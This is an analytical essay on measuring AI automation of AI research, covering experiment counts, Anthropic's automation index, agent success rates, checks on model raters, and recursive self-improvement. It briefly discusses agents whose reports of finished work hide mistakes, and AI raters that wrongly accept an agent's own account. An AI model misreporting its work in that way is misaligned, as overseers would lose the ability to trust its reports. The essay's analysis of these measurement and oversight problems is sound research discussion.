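In the weak-to-strong study, the agents could tell from a number whether each experiment had helped. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no such number. They used the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model use and additional GPU credits to produce a paper. Researchers who had written the original submissions then reviewed the papers as they would for a conference.

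The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the research. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

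Both agents had started with hypotheses much like the original authors' own, but they gave up on them too soon. The agent with the personas question had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. It then repeated its negative result on several larger models, which added runs to the log but didn't make the result more interesting. The other agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. (The instructions required a paper, so it could not simply report that it had failed.)

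The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, not to the number of experiments. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. Kirgis and colleagues then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It tried many hypotheses but had little money left to test the most promising one at scale, and it failed in much the same way.

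This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers, and newer models may do better. But OpenAI staff have noticed similar problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the weaknesses described in the company's November update.

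The results of the two studies are compatible. Agents can turn many experiments into improvements with little help when a good score exists, but without one they may run hundreds of experiments that answer the wrong question. How much a company's experiment count reveals therefore depends on whether most of its research has such a score. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, the weak-to-strong study may be the better guide, although seeing what breaks often gives a less clear-cut result than a score does. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

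The studies also show why a fall in compute per experiment is ambiguous. Wen and colleagues found that agents without a prescribed workflow ran quick tests that used little compute before committing to full training, much as expert researchers do. The agents in the other study abandoned ideas after small tests when those ideas should have been tested better. A job log would show many short runs in both cases.

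### Inflating the count

A company can raise its experiment count without inventing any runs. The simplest way is to split sweeps, so that the study of data order counts as 200 experiments instead of eight. Automatic reruns also raise the count. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of crashing and the scheduler submits a new job after every crash, the log will contain an average of 1.25 jobs per finished run.

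Ablations, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters, leave much more room to increase the number of experiments. Wen and colleagues' agents used them sensibly, to remove parts that contributed nothing. But a method with ten optional parts has ten single ablations and 1,024 possible combinations of parts. An agent can run all of them without taking up much of anyone's time, though most would teach the researcher very little.

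A company could report a lower number by packing whole sweeps into single jobs or by excluding runs below some minimum size. A minimum would exclude many trivial ablations, but also the small early tests that save compute.

Wen and colleagues used a measure that is less sensitive to such choices. They had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, then calculated the entropy to measure how evenly the agents were spread across them. The entropy is zero if all nine agents work on one family and $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits, if each works on a different one. Splitting a sweep or repeating a run doesn't change the entropy, because the agent is still working on the same kind of idea. However, the measure ignores quality, so nine bad ideas from different families would score as well as nine good ones.

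### Counting results that people used

OpenAI describes much of AI research as an effort to get an improvement into one of its core models. A company could therefore count the experiments that staff cited in a later decision, such as whether to scale up a method, or those whose results went into a major training run. Suppose a team's records for two months look like this:

| Count | Before heavy agent use | After | Increase |
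|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 1,800 | 3-fold |
| Questions studied | 40 | 60 | 1.5-fold |
| Results cited in a decision | 12 | 15 | 1.25-fold |
| Results adopted in a training run | 3 | 3 | None |

If the team had split its sweeps more finely, only the first row would have changed. Trivial ablations might also add to the second row if someone described each as a separate question, but they would rarely affect a decision. Staff could inflate the third row by citing every run they had, especially if agents wrote the memos. Adoption is the hardest to inflate, because a useless change to an expensive training run can do real damage.

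Adoptions are also rare, so a monthly count is mostly noise. If a team adopts an average of three results a month, independently of one another, it will adopt five or more in about 18% of months by chance. The training run that uses a result can also come long after the experiment. The count leaves out negative results, although a cheap experiment that stops a company from scaling up a bad idea may be worth more than a small improvement.

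The two studies above are a rough test of these counts. As far as the published results show, neither produced a method that was adopted, so a count of adoptions would treat them as equal. A count of citations would distinguish them, because Anthropic's researchers thought one of the agents' methods was promising enough to try on a production model. Citations therefore seem to be the better measure over a few months, and adoptions over several years.

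Neither count shows how much of an adopted result was the agents' work. For its November update, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, attributed all the core ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra to people, though AI models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the pre-training work had come out of conversations with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

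These are recollections, but they show that a record of adopted results would need to list both who proposed each idea and who ran the experiments. AI's share of the pre-training ideas behind GPT-6 Astra would be zero if the record listed only who proposed them, but could be large if it listed who ran the experiments. For the idea that worked only after Codex changed it, the record would need to list both Codex and the person who proposed it.

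## Can many records be combined into one measure of AI-led research?

Lines of code, tokens, chip-hours and experiments measure different parts of research, and one can rise while another falls. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together. In September 2026, Anthropic combined many of its records into one percentage. To do this, a company needs a list of the tasks that make up AI research and a scale for how much of each task AI does. Epoch AI had published both in June.

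### Epoch AI's task list and automation levels

Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Almost everything that technical staff at an AI company do fits that description. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI research alone, with over sixty tasks in six categories. The categories follow the research cycle: deciding on directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings.

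Epoch AI divides each category into subcategories. Those under "Run" include monitoring training runs, keeping chip clusters working, and keeping customer-facing models reliable. The last is necessary for an AI company but not obviously research, so a measure based on the whole list can rise because AI got better at maintaining a product.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these ratings automation levels, or AL0 to AL5.

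| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Looks things up, helps with brainstorming, polishes text | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks | Direct it closely, make the decisions, put the pieces together |
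| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course, approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI rated the tasks itself and calls the ratings quite subjective. It hopes an improved version could become a metric that forecasters can extrapolate.

The share of tasks that AI leads depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also went into more detail on tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about them. Suppose AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, or 25%, and ten of the others call for research taste. Splitting each of those ten into three makes a list of 80 tasks and lowers AI's share to 19%.

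A fixed list can also become outdated. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo with the main findings, which AI systems may not need if they can communicate with each other in other ways. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and the list would then cover none of that work.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index a prototype. The procedure has four parts:

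1. Anthropic examined internal work records, which Mint says included messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and other documentation.
2. It divided the work into different research and development tasks.
3. It used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale.
4. It combined the ratings into the share of work at each level.

The reports in Mint, Business Standard and Business Today describe the first and third parts in the most detail. They don't give the number of tasks or the weights, and they express the results as shares of "work", which could mean tasks, hours or something else.

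Claude reached AL4 on 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which, according to Mint, would require an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

The absence of AL5 fits what staff told METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR says this finding is based on what it was told, so the agreement is reassuring but doesn't independently confirm the index.

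Slack messages and documents cover work that job logs and code history miss, such as an argument about which idea to test. But they contain only what people, or their agents, write down. If a researcher posts that Claude found a bug and leaves out the hour she spent guiding it, the rater may give Claude too much credit. Once Claude's help becomes routine, she may stop mentioning it, and the rater may give Claude too little credit. Two colleagues who settle next quarter's priorities over lunch leave no record. If AI leads 26 of every 100 documented hours, and people spend another 20 hours on decisions that nobody writes down, AI leads about 22% of the total.

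The index's chart starts in August 2025, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic introduced the index only in September 2026, so it presumably rated the earlier months from old records. An advantage of this approach is that one model could have rated every month under the same instructions.

### Most of the work is just below the threshold

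If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, more than 64% is at AL3, one step below the level in the headlines. AL3 and AL4 are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model scores badly on a test, and corrects it twice before it finds the cause. A rater could treat the corrections as close direction, which would make the work AL3, or as course correction that AL4 allows.

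Small errors at this line have large effects. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the rater wrongly promotes one in ten pieces of AL3 work to AL4 but makes no other mistakes. If $x$ is the true percentage at AL4, then

$$x + 0.1\,(90 - x) = 26, \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 19.$$

If the rater promotes one in five pieces of AL3 work to AL4, a measured figure of 26% means the true figure is 10%. If the rater demotes one in five pieces of AL4 work to AL3, the true figure is 32.5%.

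The average level would be much steadier. With 26% of the work at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% at AL2, the average is 3.16. With 10% at AL4, 80% at AL3 and 10% at AL2, it is 3.00. However, an average treats the step from AL1 to AL2 as equal to the step from AL4 to AL5, which few people would accept. A company could publish the share at every level and let readers choose how to combine them.

A threshold also makes the index hard to extrapolate, because a modest improvement in a model can push many tasks past it at once. thezvi quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend on the curve used. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% around February 2027 and 90% in late 2027. An S-shaped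 (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, so later editions should help show which curve fits better. Neither curve shows when Claude would reach AL5, because the index has no work at that level to extrapolate from.

### Ten tasks and six headline figures

The weights matter as much as the ratings. Suppose a research group does these ten tasks in a week. The last column shows the estimated time people would need for each task without AI.

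| Task | Level | Human hours now | Human hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which ideas get compute | AL1 | 10 | 10 |
| Designing experiments | AL2 | 12 | 15 |
| Writing experiment code | AL4 | 5 | 50 |
| Preparing data | AL3 | 8 | 20 |
| Fixing infrastructure | AL3 | 10 | 25 |
| Launching runs | AL3 | 4 | 8 |
| Monitoring runs | AL4 | 1 | 12 |
| Plotting and comparing results | AL3, nearly AL4 | 5 | 20 |
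| Interpreting results | AL2 | 20 | 25 |
| Writing up findings | AL3 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 80 | 200 |

AI leads two of the ten tasks. A second rater then decides that the researcher only supervised the plotting, and moves it to AL4.

| Weighting | Share at AL4 before | Share at AL4 after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Human hours now | 7.5% | 14% |
| Human hours without AI | 31% | 41% |

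A company could therefore report anything from 7.5% to 41% for the same week. With sixty tasks instead of ten, reclassifying one task of average weight would change the result by less than two points. But a rater that became slightly more generous about what counts as supervision would reclassify many tasks at once, however long the list.

Weighting tasks by the hours people work now makes a task count for less as AI gets better at it, because people spend less time on it. If people in this group needed one hour to supervise the writing of code instead of five, AI's share by present hours would fall from 7.5% to 2.6%. Weighting by the hours that people would need without AI avoids this effect, but those hours are guesses.

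Statisticians who measure consumer prices have a related problem, because people buy less of the goods that become expensive. One solution is to fix a basket of goods for some years and announce any changes to it. A company could do the same with its task weights. Fixed weights would also stop agents from raising the index by doing a lot of extra work, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic.

Changes in what the company works on can also move the total. OpenAI counts the workweeks its researchers spend on each research area. The count for safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, partly because existing staff moved there. Suppose AI leads 10% of a company's safety work and 30% of its other work. If safety grows from a tenth to a fifth of all work, AI's overall share falls from 28% to 26%, even though its share within each area is unchanged. Fixed weights would also remove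 this effect, but the total would then reflect last year's mix of work.

### OpenAI's sorted tokens

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the same task framework, Epoch AI's six categories, to sort its coding agents' activity. Agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August, but high-level planning remained rare.

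OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. The small share of tokens spent on planning is little evidence for this, because planning would take few tokens even if agents did all of it. Suppose an agent reads some results, recommends the next experiment in 2,000 tokens, and then writes 500,000 tokens to carry it out. Planning makes up 0.4% of its tokens, whether the researcher follows every recommendation or ignores them all. To learn who does the planning, OpenAI would have to check whose proposals people acted on.

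The classification also leaves out human work. It shows how agents divide their own tokens among activities, so coding could make up half of those tokens whether agents wrote a tenth of the code or nearly all of it. Anthropic's index is meant to measure AI's contribution relative to people's. The two companies' figures are therefore not comparable, even though both derive from Epoch AI's work.

### Success and intervention rates

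Both companies also measure how often their agents succeed. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Presumably an AI classifier judges both whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have needed, since there are too many sessions for people to read.

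The rates vary with the kind of work. For August to October, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In OpenAI's more detailed breakdown, agents managed only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. An overall rate can therefore rise because researchers ask agents for more summaries and less infrastructure.

Whether a task counts as a success also depends on how much help is allowed. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), a Polish report on OpenAI's September post, says that over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If so, the success rate for all such tasks, with help allowed, was more than twice the rate counting only successes without help. For example,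 if agents finished 20% of these tasks alone, they finished over 40% in total. Both rates are meaningful, but the lower one is closer to a measure of autonomy.

The difference matters for OpenAI's claim that it now has an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that needs occasional correction can still meet this definition, so the high intervention rate doesn't contradict the claim. But the success rates OpenAI highlights stop at eight hours, so readers can't use them to judge how often its agents complete work that takes days.

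Anthropic sorts its Claude Code sessions by how open-ended the task is, from trivial requests to problems without a clear specification. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the problem to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic thinks this would normally have taken two to three days.

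The 76% figure doesn't mean that Claude is better at research than OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic groups tasks by how vague they are and OpenAI by how long they take, and a vague question can have a quick answer. Anthropic also warns that changes in what staff ask for can change the rate in the short term. If employees learn which vague problems Claude handles well and keep the rest for themselves, the rate will rise even if the model stays the same.

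The session data also seem to conflict with the index. Claude's rate of 76% followed a rise of 50 points, so around November 2025 it was already completing about a quarter of the most open-ended sessions without corrections. Yet in February it led less than 1% of the work. One reason may be that a session is usually only part of a task. A researcher can run six successful sessions and still decide what each should investigate and how the answers fit together, which is AL3. Anthropic may also give each type of task a single rating based on the typical case. A type of task would then add nothing to the AL4 share until Claude usually led it, and all of it would count from then on. This would help explain why the share rose so quickly.

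### When a model rates the work of models

Chan and colleagues' argument for using several metrics depends on the metrics having different weaknesses. If one model reads the Slack messages, documents and transcripts and combines them into a single rating, its mistakes affect the reading of all three. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

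The rater may wrongly accept an agent's account of its own work. OpenAI found that apparently finished tasks can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If a researcher discovers such a mistake the next day and fixes it in a new session, a rater that reads only the first session will still count the task as a success. It will also do so if she discards the agent's answer without saying so and does the task herself.

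Anthropic has published one check of a Claude judge, from a different experiment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It chose the step from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the step from Mythos Preview in 64%. A judge biased towards AI would also produce high numbers, so Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong. In that test, the judge chose the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

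This result rules out a judge that nearly always sides with AI, but it leaves room for a smaller bias. In the worst case, the human's step was better at all 127 moments and the judge was wrong in 20% of them. If it made the same error at the same rate in the first set, and no errors in the other direction, the true share $t$ for Mythos Preview satisfies

$$t + 0.2\,(1 - t) = 0.64, \quad\text{so}\quad t = 0.55.$$

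The same correction lowers the older model's figure from 51% to 39%. The improvement between the models would be about as large as before, but the corrected figures, 39% for the older model and 55% for the newer one, would be less impressive than the published ones. Such biases tend to distort individual figures more than the change between them, as long as the judge stays the same.

The low figure for February is a similar reason to trust the index. If the rater had wrongly put 5% of lesser work at AL4 in every month, the February figure would have been about 5% instead of under 1%. But this holds only if the same model rated both months and was equally likely to make mistakes in each. More of the work may have been at AL2 in February, which is harder to confuse with AL4, whereas most of it was at AL3 by August, so a lenient rater would wrongly put far more of it at AL4.

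### Testing the rater

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the rater by using the same model with the same instructions for every edition. Anthropic releases new models every few months and will be tempted to switch to a better one. If it does, it can have both raters assess the same old records. Suppose the old rater put 26% of August's work at AL4, while the new one puts August at 30% and December at 34%. Half of the apparent eight-point rise from August to December then comes from the change of rater. However, a frozen rater may not be able to follow the work of much more capable models.

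People could also rate a random sample of the same records. They need to know what the AI did, but they should not see the model's ratings. Removing dates and model names would also help, because a rater who knows that a record is recent may expect more automation in it.

The company would then have to report how well the ratings agree, and simple percentages can mislead. Suppose Claude and a human expert rate 200 pieces of work:

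| | Human: AL4 | Human: below AL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: AL4 | 30 | 22 |
| Claude: below AL4 | 10 | 138 |

They agree on 168 of the 200, or 84%. But a rater that never gave AL4 to anything would agree with the human on 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own proportions. Here chance agreement is $0.26 \times 0.20 + 0.74 \times 0.80 = 64.4\%$, so

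$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.644}{1 - 0.644} \approx 0.55,$$

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The table also shows the direction of the disagreement: Claude puts 26% of the work at AL4 and the expert 20%. The human ratings are not the truth either. If two experts reach only 0.6 with each other, a kappa of 0.55 for Claude is about as good as anyone can expect, and the definition of AL4 needs more work than the rater does.

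Outsiders could do part of this without access to Anthropic. For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised customer transcripts, including how much autonomy users gave it and whether it succeeded. Other researchers could record their own sessions with an agent, rate them by hand, and see whether Claude gives the same ratings. For the result to apply to the index, Anthropic would have to publish the instructions it gives Claude and make the same model available.

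Only someone inside the company can check the ratings of Anthropic's records. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor metrics such as the index. These evaluators could draw the sample of records, rate it without seeing Claude's answers, and publish the task weights and how closely their ratings agree with Claude's, while keeping the Slack messages private.

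## Does more work done by AI mean faster research progress?

By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The index can't show whether research moved faster over those six months. AI could do much of the work without speeding up research, or speed it up while doing only a small share of the work.

Suppose agents take over all the coding on a project whose researchers mostly wait for training runs to finish. AI then does a large share of the work, but the results arrive at nearly the same time as before. On another project, an agent only spots a bug that would have ruined a month-long run. AI's share of the work is close to zero, yet the project ends a month earlier than it would have. A company's research can also speed up because it bought more chips or hired more people during the same period that its agents were doing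 more of the work.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can't save more time than that part took. Amdahl's law, the formula that grew out of his argument, also applies to a researcher's week:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original work time that a tool speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is the overall speed-up. If agents make coding eight times faster and coding used to take half the time, then $S = 1/(0.5 + 0.0625)$, or about 1.8. If coding used to take 80% of the time, $S$ is about 3.3.

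| Speed-up of the affected work | It took 50% of the time | It took 80% | It took 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 8-fold | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Instant | 2 | 5 | 20 |

$p$ has to be measured from before the speed-up, a period that current records don't cover. Suppose coding took eight hours of a ten-hour job ($p$ = 80%) and is now eight times faster ($s$ = 8). The job now takes three hours, one of them coding. Someone using only today's timesheets would put $p$ at 33% and calculate a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 3.3.

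The formula also treats the steps of a job as a sequence. A researcher with agents might instead run three projects at once and finish them all in the time that one used to take, although no single project would finish sooner. This would triple her output if the projects are independent, but help much less if each project needs the results of the one before.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

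Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same work. Agents also do work that people would have left undone, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic. For that work, it is unclear what should count as the original time.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends half of them coding. Agents halve her coding time, so she finishes her usual work in 30 hours, a speed-up of 1.33 times. She uses the other ten hours to have agents build analysis tools that would have taken her 160 hours by hand. If those 160 hours count the same as her usual work, she has done 200 hours of work in 40, a fivefold speed-up.

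Her choices suggest a range for the true gain. She could have spent the ten hours on more of her old work, so the tools are presumably worth at least that much to her, and her gain is at least 1.33-fold. She didn't think they were worth 160 hours of her time before she had agents, so the gain is less than fivefold. Usage logs and code history can't narrow this range, because they don't record what the tools were worth to her. Anthropic's poll of its researchers avoided the inflated figure by asking only about projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers leave out any benefit from new work.

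### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a gain in coding carries through to finished products. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers, covering 2022 to 2026. They used these to work out when each developer started using autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately.

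| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, which are packaged versions of a program with their own version numbers, rose by only 30%. A company could therefore report a large or a small effect from the same developers, depending on which measure it chose.

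Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At an elasticity of zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other. At 0.25, if the two have equal weight at a stage, doubling AI output alone raises the stage's total output by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

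The tools weren't assigned at random, so a developer may have adopted an agent because she was about to start a large project. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by testing the method on coding tools without AI. They also found no sign that adopters' activity had been growing faster than other developers' before adoption. The number of releases is an imperfect measure too, since a team can put more into each one. But the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally grown but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. They couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

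The study doesn't cover software that companies keep to themselves, which includes nearly everything an AI company uses for research. A better training method also doesn't need customers to find it, but it does have to pass through several stages. OpenAI lists designing the improvement, building evaluations and infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs during training, and integrating it into a core training run. The company writes that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole process.

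### When experiments need chips

If agents make labour much cheaper but the number of chips stays the same, researchers will soon have more ideas than they have the chips to test. Each additional hour of labour then contributes less. How much less depends on how well researchers can substitute labour for chips, for instance by planning experiments more carefully.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Let $L$ be labour and $C$ be chips, both relative to today's level. Two simple formulas give labour a weight of one third:

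$$\text{Flexible: } L^{1/3}\,C^{2/3} \qquad\qquad \text{Rigid: } \frac{1}{\frac{1}{3L} + \frac{2}{3C}}$$

| Effective labour, with chips fixed | Research output, flexible | Research output, rigid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 8 times | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 1.49 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.5 |

The rigid formula is Amdahl's law with $p$ at one third, and the need for chips is the part that agents can't speed up.

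Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to find out, based on changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, was inconclusive. Ideally, a company would give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieved. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.26 under one formula and 1.20 under the other, and no manager can judge such a small difference. Asking about a hundred times the labour would distinguish the formulas much better, but managers would have no experience on which to base an answer.

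The opposing view is that research itself lets the same chips do more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a new method lets researchers test an idea with an eighth of the chips, the same cluster can run eight times as many tests. Forethought concludes that progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of hardware.

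This argument works best if small experiments predict what will happen in large training runs. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pre-training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, some of the most valuable improvements would hardly show up in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation more favourable to Forethought. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would benefit from them. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might have found different algorithms.

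### Less than a doubling at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration of progress attributable to AI. One would expect this even if the eightfold increase in merged code and the fourfold gain in self-reported output were accurate, which they probably aren't. Under the flexible formula, if the number of chips is fixed, making labour eight times as productive only doubles research output, and a fourfold gain raises it by 59%. Under the rigid formula, no gain in labour could double it.

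The finding does not rule out a considerable effect. AI could have sped up research progress by 50%, or doubled its pace for a month, without a sustained doubling.

Progress does seem to have become faster by some measures. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI systems can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. But this trend covers the whole industry, and companies were buying far more chips in the same period. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that Anthropic's rapid releases, up to Mythos Preview, could be the start of an acceleration driven by the company, but that it was too early to tell.

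### Feedback from better models

If agents double researchers' productivity once, progress speeds up, but further improvements may still become harder to find. A loop in which each better model speeds up the development of the next would have much larger consequences. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two cases with a reproduction number, much like the one for epidemics. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. In the paper's simplest model, higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without moving the number across 1.

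Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar threshold. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress while the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their loop has three links:

1. A model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by some percentage, which is the main unknown.
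2. Greater research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that reaching a given capability takes less training compute. Effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled every year, so the researchers assume that 1% more of the first eventually yields 1% more of the second.
3. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

One point therefore leads to another full point only if it raises research productivity by about $1/6.5$, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

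To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. They spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Opus 4.8:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

This is a gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to another 0.6 points, those lead to about 0.3 more, and the total levels off at roughly 2.3. Feedback of this strength more than doubles the effect of each improvement, but it doesn't sustain itself. Even the eightfold figure for merged code, if taken as a measure of productivity, would give only about 14% per point.

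Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one part of research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which agents became much more useful, so the effect per point may be rising, as Cunningham and colleagues expect.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they list estimates as high as tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be about 23%.

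Changing a single input within the range of published estimates can therefore reverse the conclusion. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that passes the threshold can still stall if agents run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and agents have so far picked the low-hanging ones. Two test results are consistent with this. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up was on a program that a skilled person could have made four times faster within a day, whereas Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5% on a program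 that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Opus 4.8 started from the volunteers' 78th record-setting version, according to The Decoder. The comparison is rough because the models and programs were different. Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed.

### How the companies answer

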